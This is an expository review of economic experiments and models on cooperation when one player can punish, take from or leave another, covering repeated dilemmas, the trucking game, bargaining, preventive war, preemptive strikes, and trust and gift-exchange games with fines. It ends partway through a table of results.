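# Cooperation under unequal power to punish or leave: the experimental evidence

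## How the experiments work and what theory predicts

Experiments on cooperation under unequal power are games, usually played for money, in which one player can punish harder than another, take part of another's earnings, or leave or replace a partner who cannot do the same. An early example, from 1960, was a bargaining game about two trucking firms, and recent ones use AI agents as players. Because the experimenters set the payoffs, they can change one player's power and hold the rest of the game fixed. They observe how often players cooperate, who gets the gains and how the weaker player responds. Most designs build on either the prisoner's dilemma or the public-goods game.

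### The two basic games

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T and the cooperator earns S. The payoffs must satisfy T > R > P > S. Suppose T is $0.50, R is $0.30, P is $0.10 and S is zero. Defecting earns a player $0.50 instead of $0.30 if the partner cooperates, and $0.10 instead of nothing if the partner defects. Each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. But the joint payoff, which is the sum of all players' earnings, is $0.60 when both cooperate and $0.20 when both defect.

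The public-goods game has the same structure for a group. For example, four players each start with 20 units and decide how much to put into a shared account. The experimenter multiplies the account by 1.6 and splits it equally among all four, regardless of who contributed, so a player gets back only 0.4 of each unit contributed. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32. If one keeps all 20 units while the others contribute everything, the free rider ends with 44 and the other three with 24. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 20.

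Many experiments add a second stage in which the players see each other's contributions and can pay to reduce each other's earnings. *Asymmetric enforcement of cooperation in a social dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010) uses this design and credits it to the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. Punishment effectiveness is the amount the target loses for each unit the punisher spends. At 1:4, one unit spent takes away four. Suppose each of the three contributors above spends two units on the free rider at 1:4. The free rider loses 24 units and ends with 20, and the contributors end with 22 each. Free riding no longer pays, but the group's joint payoff for the round falls from 116 to 86. Because punishment can raise contributions and still leave the group poorer, experimenters report both contributions and earnings.

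Games differ in what happens when a player leaves. In *At-Will Relationships* (Wilson and Wu, 2016), either partner can end a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and both then collect a fixed sum for that round and every later one. The outside option is what a player earns by leaving. Mutual defection in this game pays $1.15 a round on average. Leaving for less than that hurts the person who leaves as well as the partner, so it works only as a costly punishment. Leaving for more is attractive in itself, and it changes which agreements the partners can sustain. In *Learning partner selection rules that sustain cooperation*, either player can break the tie, and a random draw supplies another partner. The outside option then depends on how the other people looking for partners behave.

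### Three kinds of unequal power

The first kind of unequal power is the power to punish. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) paired strong players with weak ones in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where strong players could do more damage by punishing.

Power to take is the ability to claim part of what another player has. It often comes with a threat. For example, *Peer effects on compliance with extortive requests* describes an "extortion game" in which one player demands money from another and may punish a refusal.

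A player's power to leave or replace a partner depends on what else the player could do. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, point out that most earlier theory gave both sides comparable outside options. A partner who can be replaced has a good deal to fear from dismissal and can do little to hurt the player who can dismiss them.

In real relationships, one party often holds several of these powers. An employer may be able to fine workers, set their wages and dismiss them. Experimenters separate the powers because they change a player's incentives at different points, as a simple calculation for the repeated dilemma shows.

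### When cooperation pays

In a repeated dilemma, the same players play a game of this type many times. If they know which round is the last, nothing they do in it can affect later rounds, so players who care only about money defect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters therefore often end the game at random. After each round, the same players meet again with a fixed probability w, called the continuation probability. With w = 0.8, a game lasts five rounds on average.

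Suppose that both players cooperate until one of them defects, and that from the next round on the defector earns v per round. Counting the current round, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w). A player who keeps cooperating expects R/(1 − w) in total. A player who defects now gets T at once and v in each later round, which comes to T + wv/(1 − w). Multiplying both sums by (1 − w) shows that cooperation pays at least as well when R ≥ (1 − w)T + wv. Solving for w gives

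w ≥ (T − R) / (T − v).

The numerator is the gain from defecting once, and the denominator is how far the defector's income falls afterwards. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, derive the same condition for the ordinary case in which both players defect for good after the first defection, so v equals P.

With T = 0.50, R = 0.30 and v = 0.10, the threshold is 0.20/0.40, or 0.5. At that value the game lasts two rounds on average. Cooperating brings 0.60, and defecting brings the same total, with 0.50 now and an expected 0.10 later. Other values of v move the threshold as follows.

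| What the defector faces afterwards | v | Lowest continuation probability |
|---|---|---|
| A fine of 0.10 in every round | 0 | 0.4 |
| Mutual defection | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| An outside option of 0.20 | 0.20 | about 0.67 |
| An outside option of 0.30 or more | 0.30 or more | none: cooperation fails |

In the last row, the defector loses nothing from the break-up. When v is 0.30, the formula gives a continuation probability of 1, which a game that ends at random can't reach.

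Each player will keep cooperating only if the continuation probability is high enough, so cooperation survives only if the probability reaches the higher of their two thresholds. Unequal power makes these thresholds differ. If the strong player has an outside option of 0.20 and the weak player has none, the strong player needs a continuation probability of 0.67 and the weak player needs only 0.4. At 0.6, cooperation would fail because the strong player would not continue, even though the weak player would.

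Power to take gives the weak player, rather than the strong one, a reason to defect. If the strong player takes 0.10 from the weak player after every round of mutual cooperation, the weak player's R falls to 0.20 and that player's threshold rises to 0.75, while the strong player's threshold drops to 0.25.

Power to punish lowers the target's v but does not change the punisher's own incentive. If only the strong player can fine, the weak player's threshold falls to 0.4 while the strong player's stays at 0.5. The pair still needs 0.5 for both to cooperate, so giving one player the power to fine does not by itself widen the range over which the two can cooperate.

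### What makes a fine credible

All of this assumes that the partner believes the punisher will impose the fine. Fining costs the punisher money and does not undo the defection. In a game with a known last round, a punisher who cares only about money would not pay for a fine at the end, and the backward argument above then removes the threat from every earlier round. The standard prediction for the extortion game is therefore that the stronger side never punishes and the weaker side refuses every demand. *Peer effects on compliance with extortive requests* reports, however, that in the original experiment the players with the power to punish used it more often and more severely as they gained experience, and most of their partners paid.

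A threat to punish can be credible because the punisher stands to gain in later rounds. At an effectiveness of 1:4, a fine of 0.10 costs the punisher 0.025. If the partner then returns to cooperation, the punisher's income rises from 0.10 to 0.30 in each later round, which justifies the cost even if the game is likely to end soon. If the partner keeps defecting or punishes back, the punisher does not recover the money. Anger or a sense of fairness can also make a threat credible. Nikiforakis and colleagues cite experiments in which people spent money to punish free riders they would never meet again. They also cite evidence that people punish less when punishing costs more, so a player with more effective punishment should find it easier to make a credible threat.

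For the threat to work, the weak player must also believe that cooperating will prevent the fine. If the strong player takes 0.10 after every round whatever the weak player does, T, R and v all fall by 0.10 and the threshold returns to 0.5, so the weak player is poorer but has no more reason to cooperate than before. Antisocial punishment, which means punishing people who cooperated at least as much as the punisher did, weakens the threat because it makes fines depend less on behaviour.

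### How well the condition predicts behaviour

Dal Bó and Fréchette tested the condition on pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants of equal power. The participants played several repeated games one after another. By the seventh, 48.83% of them cooperated in the first round where the payoffs and the continuation probability met the condition, and 13.86% where they did not. In the first repeated game, the gap was about half as large (51.23% against 34.34%). People seem to learn not to cooperate when the condition is not met, but about half of the experienced players still defected when it was met.

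One reason is doubt about the partner. The formula leaves out S, the payoff of a player who cooperates alone, because it assumes that the partner starts by cooperating. A player who thinks the partner is just as likely to always defect needs a higher continuation probability, (T − R + P − S)/(T − S), which is 0.6 with the payoffs above. In games that met this stricter condition, first-round cooperation in the seventh repeated game was 55.88%, compared with 16.10% in those that did not. Some games that met it still had little cooperation, so the threshold is best read as a limit below which cooperation should be rare.

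Theory predicts even less about who gets the gains. According to the folk theorem, players in a repeated game who value the future enough can sustain any feasible division that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone. This includes both equal and very unequal divisions. A better outside option raises the minimum a player will accept, which protects that player's share but also makes it safer for them to defect. Experiments such as Wilson and Wu's are therefore needed to find out how a change in outside options affects actual behaviour.

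### A model in which the strong player gives up first

In *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025) predict that unequal power makes cooperation harder. They use the donation game, a form of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player can pay a cost c to give the partner a benefit b. Power in their model is the ability to confer a larger benefit. The strong player gives (1 + α)b and receives (1 − α)b, where α ranges from zero (equal power) towards one. Both pay the same cost, and the benefits always add up to 2b, so changing α does not affect the joint payoff of mutual cooperation.

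The general condition gives the strong player's threshold directly. Mutual cooperation earns that player (1 − α)b − c per round, so this is R. Defecting against a cooperator saves the cost and earns (1 − α)b, which is T. After that both defect and v is zero. T − R is then c, T − v is (1 − α)b, and the condition becomes

w ≥ c / ((1 − α)b).

The weak player's threshold is c/((1 + α)b), which is lower whenever power is unequal, so the strong player's is the one that decides. Colnaghi and colleagues reach the same expression by another route, apart from writing a strict inequality. They model a population of strong players and a population of weak ones in which successful strategies spread, and find the conditions under which full cooperation is stable. With b = 3 and c = 1 the numbers are these:

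| α | Strong player earns per round | Weak player earns per round | Strong player's threshold | Weak player's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2/3 | 2/9 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1/5 |

At α = 0.5, the strong player earns 0.5 a round from cooperation but could get 1.5 at once by defecting. Forgoing that gain, equal to three rounds' income from cooperation, is worthwhile only in a long relationship. Once α reaches 2/3, the weak player's gift is worth no more to the strong player than the strong player's own gift costs, so no continuation probability is high enough to sustain cooperation. The strong player's incentive to cooperate fails before the weak player's because the weak player has too little to offer in return or withhold as punishment, not because of greed or corruption by power.

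The "strong" player has more control over the other's income but ends up with the smaller share. Outside the model, a powerful party would probably ask for something more in exchange. At α = 0.5, a transfer of 1.5 per round from the weak player would restore equal earnings, but the model has no transfers. It allows only two strategies, permanent defection and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. This excludes extortionate strategies, in which the partner gains by cooperating but the extortioner takes the larger share of the gain. Full defection is also stable at every level of power, so the threshold shows when cooperation can last but doesn't explain how it would begin.

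The best strategy also depends on the game. Colnaghi and colleagues also study the snowdrift game, in which one player's effort is enough to finish a job that benefits both. If players change between strong and weak positions and relationships are fairly short, the most successful strategy in this game is to cooperate with equals and stronger partners and defect against weaker ones. Such a strategy almost never does best in the prisoner's dilemma. In both games, average cooperation falls as inequality grows.

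These results come from equations and numerical calculations, not from experiments with people. In support, Colnaghi and colleagues cite older prisoner's dilemma experiments in which people cooperated less when payoffs were unequal, and those with less to gain were more tempted to defect. Those findings fit the mechanism, but the experiments did not test what happens when the strong player can fine, take or leave.

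### Axelrod's dominant power

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the opposite prediction in 1997. If a few very powerful actors want to promote a pattern of behaviour, he wrote, "their punishments alone can often be sufficient to establish it", even if nobody else punishes. In the public-goods game above, for example, a free rider gains 12 units by keeping the whole endowment. The other members must spend more than six units between them to wipe out that gain if they punish at an effectiveness of 1:2, but a single player who punishes at 1:6 can do it with a little over two.

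Nikiforakis and colleagues give further reasons why one strong punisher might help. Punishment is itself a kind of public good, because everyone in the group benefits when somebody disciplines a free rider but would rather somebody else paid for it. A strong player may solve this problem by acting alone. The others also know whose job it is to punish, which avoids both missed and duplicated punishment. Finally, people buy more punishment when each unit does more damage, which fits the finding that groups of equally powerful players contribute more as punishment becomes more effective.

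The same paper also identifies two dangers. If one player gains punishing power and the others lose some, so that the group's average stays the same, the strong player has less to fear than anyone in an equal group. A selfish strong player can then free ride, and members who contribute only as long as others do may follow. The group also depends more on one person's preferences, and that person may not want to enforce cooperation.

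Axelrod's prediction and the model of Colnaghi and colleagues concern different kinds of power, so both could be right. Axelrod's strong actor can punish everyone else for defecting, and he assumes that this actor wants the norm. The strong player in the model cannot fine the partner and gains little from the partner's cooperation. In a group of four, a strong punisher who wants cooperation can enforce it on three people. In a pair, the strong player can discipline only one person, and the strong player's own conduct makes up half of the result.

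## Bargaining when one side can threaten the other

In a bargaining experiment, two players both gain from an agreement but disagree about its terms. Cooperation means reaching an agreement before delay or fighting uses up much of the money. The power to harm the other side could speed up agreement if the weaker player gives way, or delay it if the weaker player resists. Psychologists began testing this with a board game about trucks.

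### The trucking game

Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss, psychologists at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described a trucking game in *The Effect of Threat upon Interpersonal Bargaining* (1960). Two players, one running a company called Acme and the other a company called Bolt, each had to move a truck to its destination as fast as possible. The quick route for both ran over the same one-lane stretch of road, which they entered from opposite ends (PsyBlog, *Negotiation In Psychology*, 2023). If the trucks met there, one had to back up. Each player also had a private road around the shared stretch, but it was so long that anyone who took it lost money on the trip. A completed trip earned 60 cents in imaginary money, minus one cent for every second it took.

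Deutsch and Krauss then gave gates on the shared road to neither player, to Acme alone, or to both. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, if Bolt tried to use the main road, Acme could close the gate, force Bolt to back up, then reopen the gate and drive through. The players were women who worked for a telephone company. Sixteen pairs played in each condition, and each pair made 20 trips. Their average total earnings, in imaginary dollars, were as follows.

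| Who had a gate | Acme | Bolt | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.22 | 0.81 | 2.03 |
| Acme only | −1.19 | −2.87 | −4.06 |
| Both | −4.07 | −4.69 | −8.75 |

When only Acme had a gate to block the road, Acme did better than Bolt, but both did worse than in the game without gates. Acme ended $2.41 worse off, and Bolt, the weak player, ended $3.68 worse off.

As PsyBlog notes, both players were better off when only one of them had a gate than when both did. Giving Bolt a gate as well as Acme increased Bolt's losses by $1.82 and Acme's by $2.88. *The Face of Bargaining*, a journal article on experiments with the same three conditions, likewise reports that agreement was hardest when both players could threaten and somewhat easier when one could, and that only pairs without threats were able to maximise their payoffs.

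Deutsch and Krauss attributed this to pride. They argued that people who can threaten others tend to do so, and that people who give in to a threat lose face, so the target resists or threatens back. When only one player has a gate, only that player can start this process, and the other has little to retaliate with.

### What the gates measured

One of the critics' objections to this reading is that the money was imaginary, so a player could hold up the other truck out of rivalry or boredom and lose nothing. Philip Gallo tested this in 1966 with a version of the game played for either real or imaginary money, and the players cooperated much more when the money was real. The large losses in the 1960 experiment are therefore a poor guide to what people would give up in a dispute with real stakes.

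The players also couldn't talk, so they had to work out any turn-taking by moving their trucks. The sensible solution over 20 trips was for Acme and Bolt to alternate going first, and pairs without gates soon managed it. A gate may have made this harder to work out, since a player who backs up to propose taking turns looks much like one who has given in to the other player's gate.

The most important objection for unequal power is that Acme could not use its gate to warn Bolt without also holding up Bolt's truck. Closing the gate also cleared the road, which was useful to Acme even if it had no wish to punish anyone. The low payoffs could therefore come more from the delays the gates caused than from threats.

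Later players also coped better with the gates. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reports that players often learned to deal with the conflict and raised their payoffs as the game went on, citing further trucking game studies by Shomer, Davis and Kelley (1966) as part of the evidence. The totals over 20 trips include both this learning period and whatever the pairs settled into afterwards.

### Deterrence or a spiral of conflict

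The order of results in the trucking game agrees with what social psychologists call conflict spiral theory. The theory holds that people who can do harm are tempted to do it and expect the same from the other side, so more power on both sides means more attacks. It predicts fewer attacks when power is unequal, because the weak player has less to attack with. Bilateral deterrence theory predicts the opposite, because two players who can both do serious damage hold back for fear of retaliation, but if only one can, that player has little to fear and attacks become more common.

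Lawler, Ford and Blegen (1988), in *Coercive Capability in Conflict*, tested the two theories in a bargaining game that removed the main ambiguity of the gates. Players exchanged offers, and they could threaten and punish each other as separate moves. The experimenters varied how much harm the players could do, and they compared pairs with equal power to pairs with unequal power. They then counted how often players used punitive tactics. The theories make these predictions:

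| Comparison | Deterrence | Conflict spiral |
|---|---|---|
| Equal power, raised for both | fewer punitive tactics | more |
| Unequal instead of equal power | more | fewer |

Two experiments supported deterrence theory and generally contradicted conflict spiral theory. This is evidence that unequal power, not just the total power in the relationship, makes punishment more frequent.

Pairs with a lot of power on both sides do not necessarily earn the most. Lawler and colleagues counted punitive acts, while Deutsch and Krauss measured money. If players punish half as often but each punishment does three times the damage, the pair loses more than before. Deutsch and Krauss also compared players who had a gate with players who had none, whereas the deterrence theory is about what happens when players who can already hurt each other become able to do more harm. A pair might do best when neither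 player can hurt the other, and still be safer when both can do a lot of harm than when both can do a little.

### When one side can afford to wait

A player can also have power in bargaining because delay costs that player less. Vollstädt (2011), in *Power Asymmetry and Escalation in Bargaining*, studied this with a game that the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982. Two players divide a sum of money. The red player proposes a division, and the blue player accepts it or makes a counteroffer, and so on until somebody accepts. Each rejection shrinks what the players can still earn, at a rate that may differ between them. If red keeps a fraction d₁ of the money after each rejection and blue keeps d₂, theory predicts that red will ask for

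(1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂)

of the total in the first round and that blue will accept at once. The formula gives a patient red player a large share, but it never predicts a delay. Blue can work out what a rejection would lead to, and red offers just enough to make it pointless.

Vollstädt gave each pair €16 to divide. In the equal condition, the money kept 60% of its value for red after each rejection and 70% for blue. Because red moved first, red's predicted share was 52%. In the unequal condition, the money kept 95% of its value for red and still 70% for blue, which raised red's predicted share to 90%. A third condition used the same unequal rates but asked players to imagine the other's position before each decision. The participants were 244 men, mostly students in Jena, who each bargained with four different partners.

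| | Equal | Unequal | Unequal, with perspective-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red's average first demand | 52.6% | 57.7% | 58.9% |
| Agreement in the first round | about 85% | about 73% | about 73% |
| Average round in which bargaining ended | 1.42 | 2.43 | 2.46 |
| Cases the computer had to stop | 0% | 2.6% | 5.6% |

The strong players asked for a little more than half, far below the 90% that theory allows them, but the weak players still rejected their offers more often. A weak player who accepted the average offer in the unequal condition would earn about €6.77. After a rejection, that player could earn at most €11.20, so rejecting paid off only if the counteroffer claimed more than 60% of that reduced amount and the strong player accepted it. Most weak players took the first offer, but those who refused seem to have been defending a norm at their own expense.

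Vollstädt suggests that the players disagreed about which norm applied. In the first round, an equal split in percentages is also an equal split in euros. In the second round, red can earn at most €15.20 and blue €11.20, so a 50–50 split in percentages gives red €7.60 and blue €5.60, while an equal split in euros gives each about €6.45. Some pairs bargained for many rounds, with each side insisting on the equal split that favored it. Asking players to imagine the other's view did not help. In 33 cases, a red player entered a first demand of more than half and admitted that he would reject it in blue's place. Red then lowered the demand in only 15 of these cases and raised it in five.

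The design leaves some doubt about whether inequality was the cause. Vollstädt created unequal power by cutting the share red lost after a rejection from 40% to 5%. This made red stronger, but it also made waiting much cheaper for red. Pairs in the equal condition may have agreed quickly because a rejection would have cost each player at least 30% of the money. A condition in which both players lose equally little from a rejection would separate these explanations. Vollstädt also cites the "Vendetta Game", an experiment by Bolle, Tan and Zizzo in which unequal power had no effect on escalation.

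### When the weaker side is about to grow stronger

The weak player's future strength can matter as much as the current balance of power. Suppose one side is stronger now but will be weaker later. The rising side can promise to be generous once it is stronger, but it will then have no reason to keep the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and use it to explain preventive wars, in which a declining state attacks while it still has the advantage.

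Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) turned a model of this problem by the political scientist James Fearon into an experiment. In each period, the rising player proposes how to divide one point, worth $1, with the declining player. If the declining player rejects the proposal, both lose 0.2 points and a lottery gives one of them the whole point in that period and every later one. The declining player's chance of winning is 0.7 if the lottery is held in the first period and 0.3 if it is held later. Rejection is somewhat like an outside option, except that both sides lose points when it is used. After each period, the game continues with probability w.

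With w = 0.7, the game lasts 3.33 periods on average. A declining player who fights at once expects 0.7 × 3.33 − 0.2, or about 2.13 points. To prevent this, the rising player can offer at most the entire first point. From the second period on, the rising player will offer only what the declining player could get by fighting then, which is 0.3 × 3.33 − 0.2, or 0.8 points. The game reaches that period with probability 0.7, so accepting is worth at most 1 + 0.56 = 1.56 points, and the declining player should fight whatever the offer.

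With w = 0.3, fighting at once is worth 0.8 points and the future is worth only about 0.07. An offer of 0.73 in the first period is then enough to keep the peace. In general, the model predicts a fight when

wp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − w)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising player's chances of winning before and after the shift and c is the cost of fighting. A higher w makes this more likely. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma a long future supports cooperation because it gives players something to lose. Here, a long future is what the declining player expects to lose.

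Thirty-six people played in each condition. They went through the experiment twice, meeting 11 partners each time, and rejected the following shares of first-period offers.

| Offers counted | w = 0.3 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All, first time through | 55% | 54% |
| All, second time through | 51% | 63% |
| 0.7 or more, first time through | 24% | 43% |
| 0.7 or more, second time through | 35% | 61% |

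The comparison across all offers provides only weak evidence, with no clear difference the first time through and a one-sided p-value of 0.08 the second time. This is partly because rising players offered more when w was high, which hid some of the difference in what declining players would accept. The difference is large among generous offers. Players behaved more as the model predicts once they had some experience, though it predicts rejection rates for generous offers close to zero in one condition and 100% in the other.

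The players who were weak at the start were thus willing to make concessions for peace, but many could not get it. In the second run of the short game, they still offered only 0.63 on average, less than the 0.73 that should have secured agreement. This helps explain why half of those offers failed too.

Tingley used the same shift in power in both conditions, so the experiment shows the effect of a longer future, not of the shift. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, varied the shift. Their game has two stages with one unit to divide in each, and a fight in either stage decides who gets both units. If the declining player wins an early fight with probability P and fighting costs C, the fight is worth 2P − C. The rising player can credibly offer at most the whole first-stage unit, so theory predicts war when 2P − C is greater than 1. With P = 0.8 and C = 0.3, for example, fighting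 is worth 1.3 and no credible offer is enough.

Players fought less often when the shift was smaller and when the rising player could make a binding promise about the second stage. This supports the commitment explanation, although the differences were much smaller than the theory implies. Free-form messages before the game also reduced fighting, as did pairing the same two players for the whole experiment. A fixed pair plays the complete game repeatedly, so a rising player who keeps a promise can benefit from it in the next game. This is compatible with Tingley's result, because raising w in Tingley's design only extends the time during which the risen player is in charge. The cost of fighting had the clearest effect. When it was very high, preventive wars almost disappeared, provided the rising player offered as much as possible in the first stage.

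### Striking first

While the attacker in a preventive war fears a bad bargain, other experiments study people who fear an attack. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced the preemptive strike game, in which two strangers each see a red button on a screen. If neither presses it before time runs out, both get the highest possible payoff. If one presses it, that player loses a small amount, and the other loses a larger amount and can no longer press. They play only once, so neither can build a reputation or take revenge.

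Simunovic and colleagues found that a significant proportion of players attacked even though neither player had anything to gain from it except safety. Players divided into arbitrary groups attacked members of their own group and of the other group at the same rate.

Even slight suspicion can make it worthwhile to strike first. Suppose that pressing the button costs 1 and being hit costs 8. A player who thinks the other will strike with probability q expects to lose 8q by waiting and 1 by striking first, so striking is cheaper once q exceeds one in eight. If the opponent has no button, q is zero and attacking wastes money, so only someone who enjoys hurting the other player would press.

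Researchers can separate fear from spite by comparing how people treat opponents who can strike and opponents who cannot. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a later study with 176 participants, confirmed that people attack in this game out of fear, not spite. Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, reached a similar result in a longer game. Players accumulated earnings over many rounds, and in any round one could "deactivate" the other. The deactivated player lost everything earned so far, faced much lower payoffs afterwards and could not strike back. Abbink and de Haan used four versions of the game to separate spite, the fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust reduced hostility considerably.

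This evidence suggests that one-sided power should lead to fewer attacks than two-sided power, because a player who alone can strike has no attack to fear. That agrees with the trucking game but seems to contradict Lawler and colleagues, who found more punishment between unequal players. The difference is probably whether the target can retaliate. In Lawler's game, a player who punishes can expect punishment in return, and equal power discourages punishment by making the expected retaliation worse. When a first strike removes the target's ability to respond, equal power gives each player a reason to strike first.

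Partly unequal power is a harder case. Suppose striking still costs 1, but the strong player's strike takes 8 from the weak player, while the weak player's strike takes only 2 from the strong one. The weak player should now strike if the chance of being attacked is above one in eight, and the strong player only if it is above one in two. The weak player therefore has more reason to attack first, even though the strong player can do more harm. A strong player who understands this has to worry about the weak player's fear, and can reduce the danger by making its own attack less likely or less harmful.

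## Trust and employment games in which only one side can fine

In the bargaining games, players could gain by refusing each other's terms. In trust and employment games, the weaker player often cooperates out of goodwill, even without a threat. A stronger player who adds a threat may gain some cooperation through fear but lose some that the weaker player would have given freely.

In the trust game, an investor decides how much money to send to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to send back. They play once and anonymously, so a trustee who cares only about money keeps everything, and an investor who expects this sends nothing. But in the original version, 30 of 32 investors sent some of their $10, according to the review *Neural correlates of economic game playing*. About half of those who sent at least $5 got back more than they had sent.

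In the gift-exchange game, a model of employment, an employer pays a wage and the worker then chooses how much effort to put in. Effort costs the worker a little and earns the employer much more, but the wage does not depend on it. A selfish worker would make no effort, and a selfish employer would pay the minimum. In experiments, many employers pay more than the minimum, and workers tend to respond to higher wages with more effort.

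Letting only the investor or employer fine should in theory help cooperation, because a trustee who would lose four units by refusing a request has a reason to return up to four. The trustee can't fine back, but still controls the money and can pay the fine and return nothing.

### When the investor can fine

*Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (Fehr and Rockenbach, 2003) reports a trust game played by students at the University of Bonn. Both players started with 10 units. The investor chose how much to send and stated how much the trustee should return. In 24 pairs, the investor could do nothing more. In another 45 pairs, the investor could also set a fine of four units, which the trustee would pay for returning less than requested. The fine cost the investor nothing, and the trustee knew about it before deciding how much to return.

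| | No fine available | Fine available but not used | Fine threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 24 | 15 | 30 |
| Amount sent | 6.5 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| Amount returned | 7.8 | 12.5 | 6.0 |
| Share of the tripled amount returned | 40.6% | 47.6% | 30.3% |
| Investor's earnings | 11.3 | 13.8 | 9.2 |
| Trustee's earnings | 21.8 | 23.5 | 22.4 |
| Joint payoff | 33.1 | 37.3 | 31.6 |

Investors who threatened a fine earned less than the 10 units they could have kept by sending nothing. Their trustees earned about as much as other trustees, even though roughly half of them paid the fine. A third of the threatened trustees returned nothing, while every trustee whose investor could have threatened a fine but chose not to returned something. A threat lowered the return by 4.56 units when the amounts sent and requested were held constant.

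However, investors chose whether to threaten a fine, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways that this calculation does not account for. Across all 45 pairs in which a fine was available, trustees returned 8.2 units on average, slightly more than the 7.8 in pairs without one. As a share of the tripled amount, they returned slightly less. Making a fine available therefore changed average returns very little, although returns differed greatly between investors who used it and those who chose not to.

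Fehr and Rockenbach think that trustees respond to what the threat reveals about the investor, so they accept a fine that protects a fair deal but resist one that enforces a greedy demand. Returning two-thirds of the tripled amount leaves both players with equal earnings. When investors asked for more than that, trustees returned 60.1% without a threat and 22% with one. When investors asked for two-thirds or less, the shares were 43% and 35.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence for this contrast is thin, because only 15 investors gave up the fine and the comparison splits them into two groups.

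Most investors threatened a fine anyway. Fehr and Rockenbach repeated the game with 50 new pairs, first showing the investors how trustees had responded to threats in the earlier run. Of the 50 investors, 34 still chose the fine, which suggests that many wanted to punish cheats even at a cost to themselves. In *Trust and Trustworthiness Among CEOs*, Fehr and List (2004) likewise report that 60% of chief executives and 80% of students used the threat when they had it, although it substantially reduced their earnings.

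### Intention or incentive

A trustee threatened with a fine might return less because they resent the investor's distrust, or because a fine makes them think about the decision as a matter of cost, whoever imposed it. *When Punishment Fails* (Houser, Xiao and colleagues, working paper 2005, journal version 2008) separated these explanations by imposing some of the threats at random.

They used the same game with $10 for each player and a $4 fine. In 149 pairs, the investor decided whether to threaten the trustee with the fine. In another 117, the experimenters drew envelopes in front of the trustees to decide which of them would face the fine. The investors in these 117 pairs made their choices without knowing about the fine. The trustees knew this, so they had no reason to blame the investors for it.

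Among trustees who received a fair request, meaning one for no more than two-thirds of the tripled amount, the average returns were nearly identical:

| Share of the tripled amount returned | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Investor decided | 27.2% | 31.9% |
| Chance decided | 29.1% | 31.8% |

Threatened trustees returned no less when the investor was responsible for the threat than when the investor was not. Trustees also did not reward investors who could have threatened them but chose not to, whereas those in Fehr and Rockenbach's experiment did. The samples were too small to rule out a moderate effect of intention, since the true difference between the two kinds of threat could be about 12 percentage points in either direction.

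The averages don't show a large change in how trustees behaved. The fine was always $4, so it was a strong incentive to meet small requests but a weak one to meet large requests. Houser and colleagues divided the requests at $8 and combined the threats made by investors with those made by chance.

| Request | Fine | Returned nothing | Returned part | Returned the full request or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
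| Under $8 | No | 19% | 57% | 23% |
| Under $8 | Yes | 22% | 8% | 69% |
| $8 or more | No | 25% | 51% | 25% |
| $8 or more | Yes | 46% | about 25% | 30% |

Most trustees returned part of what the investor wanted when there was no threat of a fine, but under the threat they tended to return either the full amount requested or nothing. Partial returns make little financial sense under that threat, because the trustee gives up money and still pays the fine. The threat tripled full compliance when requests were small, but nearly doubled the share of trustees who returned nothing when requests were large.

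Houser and colleagues conclude that a fine shifts people's attention from what is right to how much they will earn. In questionnaires after the game, trustees without a threat often mentioned avoiding guilt, while threatened trustees more often mentioned earnings. The shift was incomplete, because a trustee who cared only about money would refuse any request above $4, yet 30% of those threatened with a fine over requests of $8 or more still paid in full.

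*How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) used a trust game without fines and also found little sign that intentions matter. Receivers who got money automatically did not return significantly less than those whose partner had chosen to send it. The study repeated an experiment by Cox (2004), which had found that receivers returned significantly less when the money came automatically.

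### When the employer can fine

In earlier gift-exchange experiments, workers sometimes made less effort when employers could fine them. Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson (2015), in *When Do Punishment Institutions Work?*, varied the strength and timing of fines to find out why. They recruited 216 students at Williams College, with 36 in each of six conditions. Each student played five rounds as an employer and five as a worker, without knowing who their partner was.

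The employer started a round with 100 points and the worker with 20. The employer paid a wage of between 20 and 90 points, and the worker chose an effort level from 0 to 3. The four levels cost the worker 0, 4, 10 or 18 points and earned the employer 0, 30, 60 or 90. For each effort level, the employer could spend up to five points on punishment. Each point spent took one point from the worker in the weak conditions and three in the strong ones.

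In the announced conditions, the worker saw the fine for every effort level before choosing how much effort to make. The employer could fine the worker up to 5 points with weak punishment, enough to make an effort of 1 worthwhile for a selfish worker, and up to 15 points with strong punishment, enough for an effort of 2. In the other conditions, the employer either set the fines in secret or chose a fine after seeing the worker's effort.

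The averages are below, with earnings in rounded points. Where Aquino and colleagues do not report one side's earnings, the figure is calculated from their other averages.

| Employer's power to fine | Effort | Wage | Employer's earnings | Worker's earnings | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 48.7 | 83 | 63 | 146 |
| Weak, announced | 0.59 | 32.9 | 83 | 48 | 130 |
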